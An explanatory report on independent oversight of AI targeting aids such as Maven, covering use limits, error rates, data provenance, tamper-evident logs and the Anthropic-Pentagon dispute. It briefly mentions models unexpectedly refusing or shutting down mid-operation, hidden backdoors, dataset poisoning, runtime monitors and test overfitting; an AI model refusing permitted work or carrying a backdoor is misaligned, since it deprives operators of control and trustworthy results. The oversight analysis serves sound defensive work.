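# Independent oversight of military AI decision-support models: use limits, error analysis, calibration and suspension

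## What are AI decision-support systems in targeting, and what is independent oversight of them?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to recommend, rank or describe options for a person who then decides. Armed forces use these systems for logistics, staff paperwork and fighting. Their most serious use is in targeting, where the options are people and things to attack. A nomination is a single recommendation of a target by the system. Independent oversight is review by a body that does not build, buy or command the use of the system and has its own access to evidence of how well the system works.

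*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems by philosophers and engineers, dates decision-support software to the 1970s. The early programs followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Developers now mostly train models on examples. A trained model can pick a tank out of drone video, but nobody can check it by reading its rules, as they could with a decision tree. To judge whether it works, an outsider needs to see test results and the data behind them.

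### From sensor data to a strike

Military writers often describe combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Wood and colleagues place decision support in the first three stages, where software turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, then proposes and ranks courses of action.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pieces its workings together from public demonstrations, interviews and Palantir's documentation. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds detail from a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Together they give roughly this sequence:

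1. Data arrive from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and documents. In 2024 the installation at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target (detection).
3. The models attach a label to the object, and a human analyst reviews and validates the label (identification).
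4. The system sorts candidates into lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranks them by strategic importance.
5. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel (matching of weapons).
6. The system drafts a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
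7. A person orders the strike from the same interface and watches the result through the same sensors. Damage reports then feed a new target list.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The chosen target prepares to move, so an analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers one, shows that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and revises the harm estimate. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to people nearby. They make the decision, but the list, the confidence level and the harm estimate all came from the software, and a wrong label at step 3 would already have affected the target's rank,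 the choice of weapon and the strike plan.

These systems appeal to militaries because they save time and manpower. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Official claims about time saved are less precise. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to a House subcommittee, describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" on one page and from "weeks to hours" on the next. The two figures probably refer to different parts of the process, since the longer one concerns synchronising targeting across a whole theatre.

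### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system only makes recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. US commanders stress this difference. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, one of them called it the distinction "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain."

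Rules for autonomous weapons focus on whether a human exercises judgment at the moment of engagement. Software that only makes recommendations leaves that judgment to a human by design, so it either satisfies such rules trivially or falls outside them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that nominates targets for ordinary weapons.

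Whether that omission matters depends on what the human can do. An analyst with enough time, the raw imagery and the authority to say no can catch a faulty nomination. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are less hopeful, because the system has shaped the choice before the person comes to it, and because recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses before Congress in September 2026 similarly said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The human check still has some value, but the presence of a human is weak evidence of the model's quality, which somebody has to establish separately.

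### Image-recognition models and general-purpose models

Maven contains at least two kinds of model, which need different tests. A computer-vision model does one narrow job, and its output has a fixed form (a box, a label, perhaps a score). A tester can count its mistakes on images whose contents are known.

Developers train general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, on massive datasets. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, calls these foundation models. Maven users ask them questions in plain language and have them summarise documents. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS draws on, that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models and help develop courses of action. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting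 five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that narrow models "do one task and stay fixed" while generative ones do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before fielding is no longer enough. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since armed forces also retrain vision models, and a fixed model can fail when its surroundings change. They argue more convincingly that the reliability of general-purpose models varies enormously by task. On one 2025 benchmark, leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those levels are no guide to current models, but the width of the range still matters, because a good score for summarising reports is little evidence of how well the same model ranks targets.

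The two kinds of model also work in series. CSIS describes demonstrations in which a language-model agent takes detections from drone sensors and produces insights and recommendations. A vision error can then appear in fluent text, without the yellow box that an analyst could otherwise re-examine.

### Operation Epic Fury

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to use software to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir replaced it. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), every US combatant command now uses the platform. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September.

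The war with Iran came between those dates. The US air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and the Pentagon dates its end to 5 May, according to LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The number of targets hit had passed 5,500 by 11 March. Klare cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 after 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

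A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, which gives a sense of how much checking a force must organise if it intends to check every nomination. The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and planners may have chosen fixed sites long before. The published totals count targets struck, but do not include how many nominations the software made, how many of those analysts rejected, or how many proved wrong.

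DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Cooper confirmed US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said humans would always make the final decisions, but did not identify any system. Stanley went further in the statement to Congress, crediting Maven and a companion data platform with having "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets. "Enabled" could mean that a vision model found a target that morning, or that Maven merely displayed a bunker planners had known about for years. The Pentagon declined to provide specific examples from the conflict when Breaking Defense asked for them for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

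*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes a court filing in which Stanley also discussed a language model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Most of the press had written about a different model. Stanley stated that Grok is deployed in Maven for targeting among other missions, and that it helped US forces deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days. Stanley did not say how operators used it. The filing supported a government motion to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so the department had a reason to stress how much it needed the model.

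The evidence for the role of Claude, Anthropic's model, is weaker. Palantir is publicly known to have brought Claude to classified networks in late 2024, and CSIS identifies Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions. The Wall Street Journal first reported its use in the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, which itself relies on unnamed sources. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carried a later Washington Post report that the military had relied on Maven with Claude to strike 1,000 targets in a day. According to The Decoder's summary of press accounts, the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

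Pentagon officials cited in TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* described more limited uses, namely summarizing dense documents and helping with logistics data. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of its models, and says that operational decisions belong to the military.

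Later writing presents these reports with more certainty. Kane and Chaudhry state without qualification that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. They appear to merge the hundreds of targets that the system reportedly suggested with the thousand that US forces struck. Stanley's account of Grok in the first four days is also hard to reconcile with a 2026 statement by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified systems. Nobody has publicly resolved this conflict. CSIS quotes Michael's remark in explaining why Anthropic would be hard to replace.

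The department has since begun removing Claude. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October. Overseers cannot treat test results for Claude as evidence about the models that replace it.

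### How to describe a model's errors

A false positive is a nomination of something that is not a lawful target of the stated kind. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to nominate. This definition of a false positive is stricter than the usual one in computer vision, where a correctly labelled object does not count as an error. A model can correctly label a lorry and still contribute to an unlawful nomination if the lorry is carrying flour rather than rockets.

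Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of nominations that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In a hypothetical area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are missile launchers. A model nominates 120 vehicles as launchers and is right about 80. Its recall is 80 percent, because it found 80 of the 100 launchers. Its precision is 67 percent, because 40 of its 120 nominations were other vehicles. A vendor could truthfully advertise the model as 99.4 percent accurate, because it classified all but 60 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, even though a third of its nominations were wrong. Developers can usually raise recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse. If they lower the score required for a nomination, the model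 misses fewer launchers but wrongly nominates more other vehicles.

All such figures depend on ground truth, the best later knowledge of what a nominated object or person really was. The people who label the images provide it in a test, but it is scarce in war. A strike may destroy the evidence, and a damage report can describe the crater without establishing what stood there. The records that analysts compare against may also be years out of date, as the maps reportedly were for the school in Minab that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran campaign.

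Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it processes in use. The cause may be snow, a new camera, or an enemy who has started to hide launchers under tarpaulins. It can also be a change in how common launchers are. Suppose the model above is used, with no change to its software, in a district with 10,000 vehicles and only 10 launchers, and performs as well on each kind of vehicle as before. It finds 8 of the launchers and again flags about 40 other vehicles, so its precision drops from 67 percent to about 17 percent.

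### Four tests of independence

Almost every armed force that deploys a model will say that someone has tested it. How much an outsider can rely on the result depends on the tester's position, which four questions help to establish.

The independence of oversight depends on who pays for it, who appoints the reviewers, who holds the data and who can stop fielding. A tester funded from the programme's budget has something to lose by reporting bad results. If the official responsible for fielding the model can also replace the head of the review, the reviewer has a reason to avoid displeasing that official. An overseer needs direct access to the test sets, the logs of nominations and the later findings about what was hit, not just a summary prepared by the programme. Some reviewers can keep a model out of service, while others can only advise.

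The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley heads, is an example of how the tests work. It has principal responsibility both for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing its responsible use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. A March 2026 memo also put the office in charge of Maven. The office's Responsible AI Division is responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and for streamlining policy barriers. In the statement to Congress, Stanley wrote of AI-enabled warfare that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users.

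An office in that position may do excellent testing. Few outsiders could match its staff, who have the clearances, know the software and can get a fault repaired quickly. But the office pays for the review and appoints the reviewers, and if it has any power to halt Maven, using it would mean halting its own flagship programme. GAO, by contrast, answers to Congress, but its review of the office ends in recommendations. Of the four tests, access to data probably has to come first, because even a body with secure funding, secure tenure and a veto would have no basis for using the veto if it saw only the programme's own slides.

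An overseer that passed all four would have six main things to demand of a programme:

- The programme states in writing the tasks, places, conditions and users for which the model has approval, and those for which it does not.
- It keeps records that let an outsider trace the training data, the test data and the information behind each nomination.
- It measures errors separately for each type of target, population and environment in which the model will work.
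- It shows that the model's confidence scores are true, so that of nominations marked 90 percent about 90 percent prove right, and that operators use the scores well.
- It lets skilled testers try to deceive, corrupt and break the model before an enemy does.
- It sets in advance the conditions that will take the model, or one of its uses, out of service, and the conditions for its return.

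## What must a statement of use limits contain?

A statement of use limits ties a model's approval to its operating envelope, the range of conditions that the test evidence covers. A commander who receives a nomination from outside that range has no measured error rate to go by, however well the model performed in trials.

### From model cards to a military form

The statement of use limits derives from two civilian documents. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that developers publish with a trained model. It lists intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for different groups and conditions. Makers of automated cars adopted the operational design domain, a description of the roads, speeds, weather, hours and places for which engineers built a driving system. A model card only informs its readers, but a highly automated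 car that leaves its design domain has to hand control back to the driver or stop safely.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require military AI systems to meet standards of privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each certified system would have to come with a model card listing the training data and its known gaps, the range of conditions in which testers validated the system, the conditions likely to degrade its performance, its known failure modes, and the uses for which it is not certified.

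ARI wants this done early because a buyer can do little about a model's training data once the model is fielded. In the group's best example, analysts tried to use Maven's vision models to follow refugee movements when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The models had been trained on imagery of Afghanistan and were of little use until developers added new satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. If the models had come with a card that listed "no European imagery", analysts could have known about this limit before the invasion.

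The proposal does not name anyone to check the card, and a supplier that writes its own has an incentive to set the use limits too wide. A card finished before the contract also cannot cover matters that the armed force decides later, such as who will use the model and what checks they must make, so the buyer has to add those parts.

### The items one by one

The statement should first define the approved task precisely enough for a tester to reproduce it. "Marks possible vehicles in video for an analyst to examine" meets this standard, but "supports targeting" does not, because it could cover anything from sorting video to proposing a strike. The statement should also define target classes as types of object with a recognisable appearance, since a camera can record that a vehicle has tracks and a turret, but not who owns it or what it is carrying. Including a class such as "hostile vehicles"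 would build a legal judgment into the software.

The statement should describe the model's input by sensor, terrain, weather and region. The sensor entry should cover the type of camera, its resolution, and the height and angle of view. Region should have its own entry even where the terrain looks alike, because tractors, lorries and paint differ from country to country. ARI cites a warning from Georgetown researchers that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not do well on images of Russia or Germany.

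The drafters should list the combinations of conditions that testers tried, because results for each condition separately don't show how the model performs when conditions are combined. A model tested with an infrared camera in summer and a colour camera in snow has not been tested with infrared in snow. Three sensors, four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three altitude bands make 144 combinations, and testing each on 100 vehicles would require 14,400 examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. If the drafters extend the approval to untested combinations by inference, they should give their reasons.

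Required human checks should be acts that a supervisor can verify. "A second analyst labels the vehicle from unmarked video" is better than the overly vague "A human reviews each nomination" because it leaves a record of the label and the time. The entry on users should state what training they need and how recent it must be.

Any use outside the approved list is forbidden by default, but the drafters should still name the prohibited uses that people will be tempted to try, such as applying a vehicle recognition model to people. They should also state whether each prohibition follows from a failed test or from the lack of one. A failed test reveals a danger, whereas an untested use may need only a few more flights to evaluate. The drafters should describe known failure modes specifically enough for an analyst to watch for them, as in "confuses combine harvesters with tanks" rather than "performance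 may vary."

Approval applies only to one version of the model. Directive 3000.09 already has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, quoted in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist in the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit. Under that rule, an earlier approval does not carry over to a variant if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. A programme could argue that its changes are not substantial. A stricter rule would be workable for decision support, under which any change to the model suspends the approval until a standard set of tests has been run again.

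An expiry date forces a review of the statement even if every entry still seems true, which helps to catch changes that nobody announces, such as new camouflage. A move to a new theatre should trigger a review sooner. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (CNAS, 2024), written by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, recommends that programmes identify and remedy hazards before they deploy a system in any new operational context.

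The last item is the evidence behind each limit, with a reference that the overseer can follow to the raw results. A statement for an invented vehicle-recognition aid, with invented figures, might read:

> Fieldglass 2.3 marks possible tracked armoured vehicles and wheeled rocket launchers in daytime colour video, so that an image analyst can decide which to examine. Approval covers the K4 camera at 2,000 to 4,000 metres over open farmland in Region North, from April to October, with visibility above five kilometres. Before anyone adds a vehicle to a target list, a second analyst must label it from unmarked video, and a source other than this camera must confirm it. Both analysts must have passed the Fieldglass course within the past year. Nobody may use the model to judge whether a vehicle is military or civilian, to identify people, or to estimate how many civilians are nearby. Use in towns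 is prohibited because the model failed its test there (41 of 100 markings were wrong). Use in snow or on thermal video is prohibited because nobody has tested it. The model confuses combine harvesters with tracked vehicles and misses most launchers under netting. Approval applies only to the software file with the fingerprint given below, and ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model is retrained. The evidence is in test report 14, which covers 2,600 vehicles filmed on 58 flights over Region North. The overseer has the raw results for every limit above.

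### Which limits can software enforce?

Drone video usually comes with data about the camera, its position, its altitude and the time. A small program can compare these with the approved range before the model processes a frame, then reject the frame or pass it on with a warning. Engineers call it runtime assurance when a simple monitor supervises a complex component, and the Department of Defense guidebook includes an architecture for it.

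| Limit | What software can check | What depends on orders and training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, altitude, region, season | Data attached to the video | Noticing that the landscape has changed, for example after flooding |
| Weather | Visibility reports, image contrast | Noticing local smoke or dust |
| Target classes | Blocking any label not on the list | Judging whether the object is a lawful target |
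| Trained users | Login tied to course records | Not lending the login to a colleague |
| Second analyst | A second login and a separate label | Looking properly before labelling |
| Prohibited uses | Blocking export to other systems | Not copying coordinates by hand |
| Version and expiry | File fingerprint and clock | Planning a replacement in time |

Coordinates alone would have shown that Maven's models were being used far from Afghanistan, so ARI is too pessimistic about simple cases when it argues that neither the operator nor the system can flag a model's errors in real time in an unfamiliar environment. Its argument is more accurate for changes inside the approved region. Statistical detectors can score how far an image is from the training data, but they miss some strange images and flag some ordinary ones, so the programme has to test the detector too.

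Refusal suits conditions in which the model has failed a test. A warning may be enough where evidence is limited, although analysts who see a warning on every third frame will stop reading them. A refusal in the middle of an attack can be dangerous. One solution is to let a named commander override refusals for a few hours, with a log entry sent to the overseer.

Software can also impose a delay. ARI proposes a minimum decision window of five seconds before autonomous lethal engagements, and a programme could put a similar timer on an analyst's approval button. But a timer does not show that the analyst looked at anything. ARI's evidence for five seconds includes a laboratory study of car drivers, and the same paper describes ten seconds or less as too short for an operator to take in a recommendation and override it.

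When a use limit depends on orders, the people carrying out those orders need to understand the machine. In the 2003 Iraq war, after a Patriot missile battery had shot down a friendly Tornado jet, the US Army told units to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, which caused the system to fire automatically at another friendly aircraft. According to the analysis that ARI cites, the director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure. The standby order was sensible, but training had not made its purpose clear enough for the director to act on it in a crisis.

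### General-purpose models and approval by use

Every entry in the Fieldglass statement depends on a fixed task, but users of a language model set a new task with each question. The input can be any text, so a list of sensors or terrains cannot define its limits. Testers have no agreed right answer for much of the output, such as a draft course of action.

Even the model's version is hard to specify. The experts convened for the CNAS paper call for special attention to fine-tuning and to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. Adding a thousand intelligence reports to the document store can change the answers without changing the model file. The version entry therefore has to cover the standing instructions, the document store and any connected tools.

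Official guidance leaves much of this open. The 2025 edition of the Department of Defense guidebook defers the testing of generative AI to later editions. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of their release, and on 1 May the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. They find no matching growth in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

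A common reply is that an office should approve each use of a language model rather than the model itself. For example, it might approve extracting place names and dates from intercepted messages in Persian, for analysts who can see the original text. This use has a defined input, and a linguist can mark each answer right or wrong, so testers can write a statement of use limits for it much as they did for Fieldglass.

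A chat box makes it easy to go beyond an approved use. An analyst with permission to extract place names can type a question about which place to strike first. The programme can prevent this by replacing the text box with a button or a fixed form. Approved uses can also be chained, as when extracted names are used to write a summary and the summary is used to produce a ranking. The chain needs its own approval because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of four steps is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81 percent of the time.

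A force with 40 approved uses and a new model every month would also have to run 480 retests a year for each supplier. Automated tests with known answers could probably keep up, but trials with human analysts could not. Any use that needs such trials would have to stay on an older version for longer, which conflicts with the 30-day rule. In addition, some faults, such as a hidden backdoor, are in the model itself and affect every use at once.

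Approval by use is still the better rule, provided that it is supported by a file on the model's security, provenance and version. The main drawback is that people who produce nominations could no longer use open-ended chat for that work, and would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who may limit the use of a general-purpose model reached the courts. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defended Anthropic's two contractual exclusions on different grounds. Amodei, the company's chief executive, called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, even where the law does not yet prohibit it. He argued that frontier AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day prove critical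 to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted.

The Pentagon believed the government should decide which lawful uses to make of a product it buys. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that a memo of 9 January gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Supporters make a constitutional argument for this view. Thayer (2026) argues in *In Claude We Trust?* that the federal government, including Congress, should set the terms of war, and that no company should dictate them.

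Officials also had a practical worry that Anthropic might change or disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. In a memorandum, Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

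On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused. On 3 March, 53 days into the 180 that the January memo had allowed, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on a different law for each of the two designations, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a broader supply-chain law of 2018.

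The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic had told the court that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive subversion and not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

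Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it said the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending then, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. In any case, the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Citing the BBC on 5 October, 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the removal had overrun a deadline at the end of August.

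### Supplier restrictions and tested limits

Neither side offered a statement of use limits. Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance rests on values and would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Its exclusion of autonomous weapons rests on a factual claim, but Amodei's statement gives no error rate, test conditions or threshold at which the exclusion would end. Neither exclusion covered nominating targets for a person to approve, and Anthropic, as the supplier, is not an independent overseer.

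Permission for "any lawful use" settles who decides how a model is used, but not which tasks the model can do reliably. An analyst may lawfully ask a model to rank targets from messages in a dialect on which nobody has tested it, and the ranking may be worthless. Rinehart similarly criticises the Pentagon for wanting broader rights with less testing while turning down joint research that would have built its own expertise. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". That may be sound procurement law, but anyone who approves a model for targeting has to make that inquiry, at least for the uses they approve.

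According to Reuters, the majority also cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly during an operation. This fear is reasonable and applies to any software that can block a request, including a gate that enforces an operating envelope. The risk is easier to manage when the armed force writes the gate's rules, rehearses with them and controls the override.

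A statement of use limits should list a supplier's restriction on a separate line, with its source. Lawyers can remove such a restriction by renegotiating the contract, whereas a limit based on tests should change only in response to new test results. If the next supplier accepts "any lawful use", the department gains permission to use the model for more tasks but has no more evidence that the model can do them.

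## How can training, test and target data be traced?

The statement of use limits for Fieldglass, the invented vehicle-recognition aid, refers the overseer to test report 14. That reference is useful only if the overseer can trace it to the video, labels and model file that the testers used. Engineers call this documented history provenance. A programme needs it to trace each model version to its training data, labels and suppliers, each test result to its test set, and each nomination to its inputs and to what people did with it.

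### From a model version back to its training data

The training record starts with the fingerprint of the model file, a short code that a standard program computes from the file's contents. Changing one number in the model changes the code, so an overseer can confirm that the version in the field is the one testers examined. The record links this fingerprint to the training images, the labelling instructions, the supplier of each batch, the training settings and any older model the developers started from.

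Suppose analysts notice that Fieldglass keeps marking grain trailers as rocket launchers. An engineer with the training record can search for trailers labelled as launchers, find that one contractor supplied all 400 in a single week, and list every other model trained on the same batch. Without the record, the developers can add more pictures of trailers and test whether that helps, but they won't know what else the contractor got wrong.

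The unit may want the previous version back in the meantime. Retraining on the old data would rarely reproduce it, because training involves random choices. The programme therefore has to archive the model file, along with the software that prepares the images, the score required for a nomination, and the test results that show the old version was better.

A data bill of materials is an inventory of a model's training, test and target data that a computer can search. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that a buyer can find every product that contains a faulty one. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, favour such an inventory because current guidance is weak on tracing models and data. The inventory would also narrow the search if an enemy had poisoned a dataset. However, an inventory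 can be complete and accurate and still list bad data.

Suppliers of general-purpose models seldom disclose their training data in full. An armed force can ask a supplier to let a security-cleared overseer inspect the records, or at least to answer specific questions, such as whether the data include a given set of test items. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can still measure the model's errors on fresh material but often cannot explain them. The contract should also give the force its own copy of each approved version of the model, since a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can replace or retire it.

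### Label quality and the age of data

Labels are human judgments, and some are wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3 percent of the test labels in ten widely used public datasets were errors. Military images are probably harder to label, since a vehicle filmed from several kilometres away may cover only a few dozen pixels.

One check is to have two people label the same images separately. Simple agreement can look impressive when the target is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 50 of 1,000 images as launchers, but choose the same image only 30 times. They agree on 960 images, or 96 percent, mostly because both left the empty fields unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

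kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people would agree on 90.5 percent of the images by chance, so kappa is only 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed on fewer than half of the 70 images that at least one of them marked as a launcher.

Two labellers can agree and both be wrong, for example if their instructions contain a mistake. An overseer should therefore draw a random audit sample and have specialists relabel it using better evidence, such as closer images or reports from the ground. The sample must include enough items from each class, because 300 items drawn from the whole dataset might include only a handful of launchers. Even if auditors find no mistakes among 300 launcher labels, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent.

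Every label also needs the date of the evidence behind it. A label describing a building's use can become wrong when that use changes, whereas a tank in a 2012 picture is still correctly labelled as a tank. The date the file was last reviewed is not enough, because the reviewer may have looked at the same old picture.

### From a test result back to the test set

Developers should divide video between the training and test sets by flight, and preferably by place. If they pool the video and set aside every fifth frame for testing, the score will be too high, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and the test set will be full of vehicles that were also in the training set. The test record should list the flights so that an overseer can search both sets for duplicates.

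If the developers deposit a fingerprint of the test set with the overseer before training begins, the overseer can later prove that nobody has altered the set, but not that the developers never trained on it. It is better for the overseer to keep the test set and run the test, and better still to film new video after the developers have handed over the model. Filming new video also works for a general-purpose model whose training data are secret, provided that the supplier cannot update the model between the handover and the test.

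The overseer should log every run, including the failures. A team that tries 20 versions on the same test and reports the best score has partly fitted its model to the test, even if no test image entered the training data. To reproduce the result, an outsider also needs the scoring program, because a small change in the scoring rules, such as how closely a box must fit the vehicle, can change the same model's score.

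### From a nomination back to its inputs

The log entry for a nomination should contain the image and any database records the software used, with their dates, as well as the model version, the label and the confidence score. It should also record what appeared on the analyst's screen, what the analyst did and when. For a language model, the entry should contain the question, the documents the software retrieved and the full answer.

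With such an entry, an investigator can run the same model on the same inputs. If the model produces the wrong label again, the fault is in the model or its data. If the model's label was right and an analyst changed it, the investigator should look at the analyst's reasons. The investigator can also correct one input and see whether the nomination disappears. Language models may answer differently each time, so this experiment would need many runs with them.

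People under investigation have a reason to alter the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to everything that follows. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the fingerprints. To make this detectable, the programme sends the latest fingerprint to the overseer every hour, and the overseer later compares it with the log. Web browsers rely on similar public logs to detect falsely issued security certificates.

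This method protects entries already in the log, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written or detect a nomination that was never logged. The software should therefore log each nomination before displaying it.

### Storage, secrecy and poor connections

Storage is affordable if the programme stores only selected video. A ten-second clip at five megabits a second takes up about 6 megabytes, so clips for a million nominations would need only 6 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. A hundred drones filming around the clock would produce about 2,000 terabytes a year. But if the programme keeps only the clips that led to nominations, an overseer cannot find the targets that the model missed. Keeping a random 1 percent of the other video would take up another 20 terabytes a year and let the overseer search that sample for missed targets.

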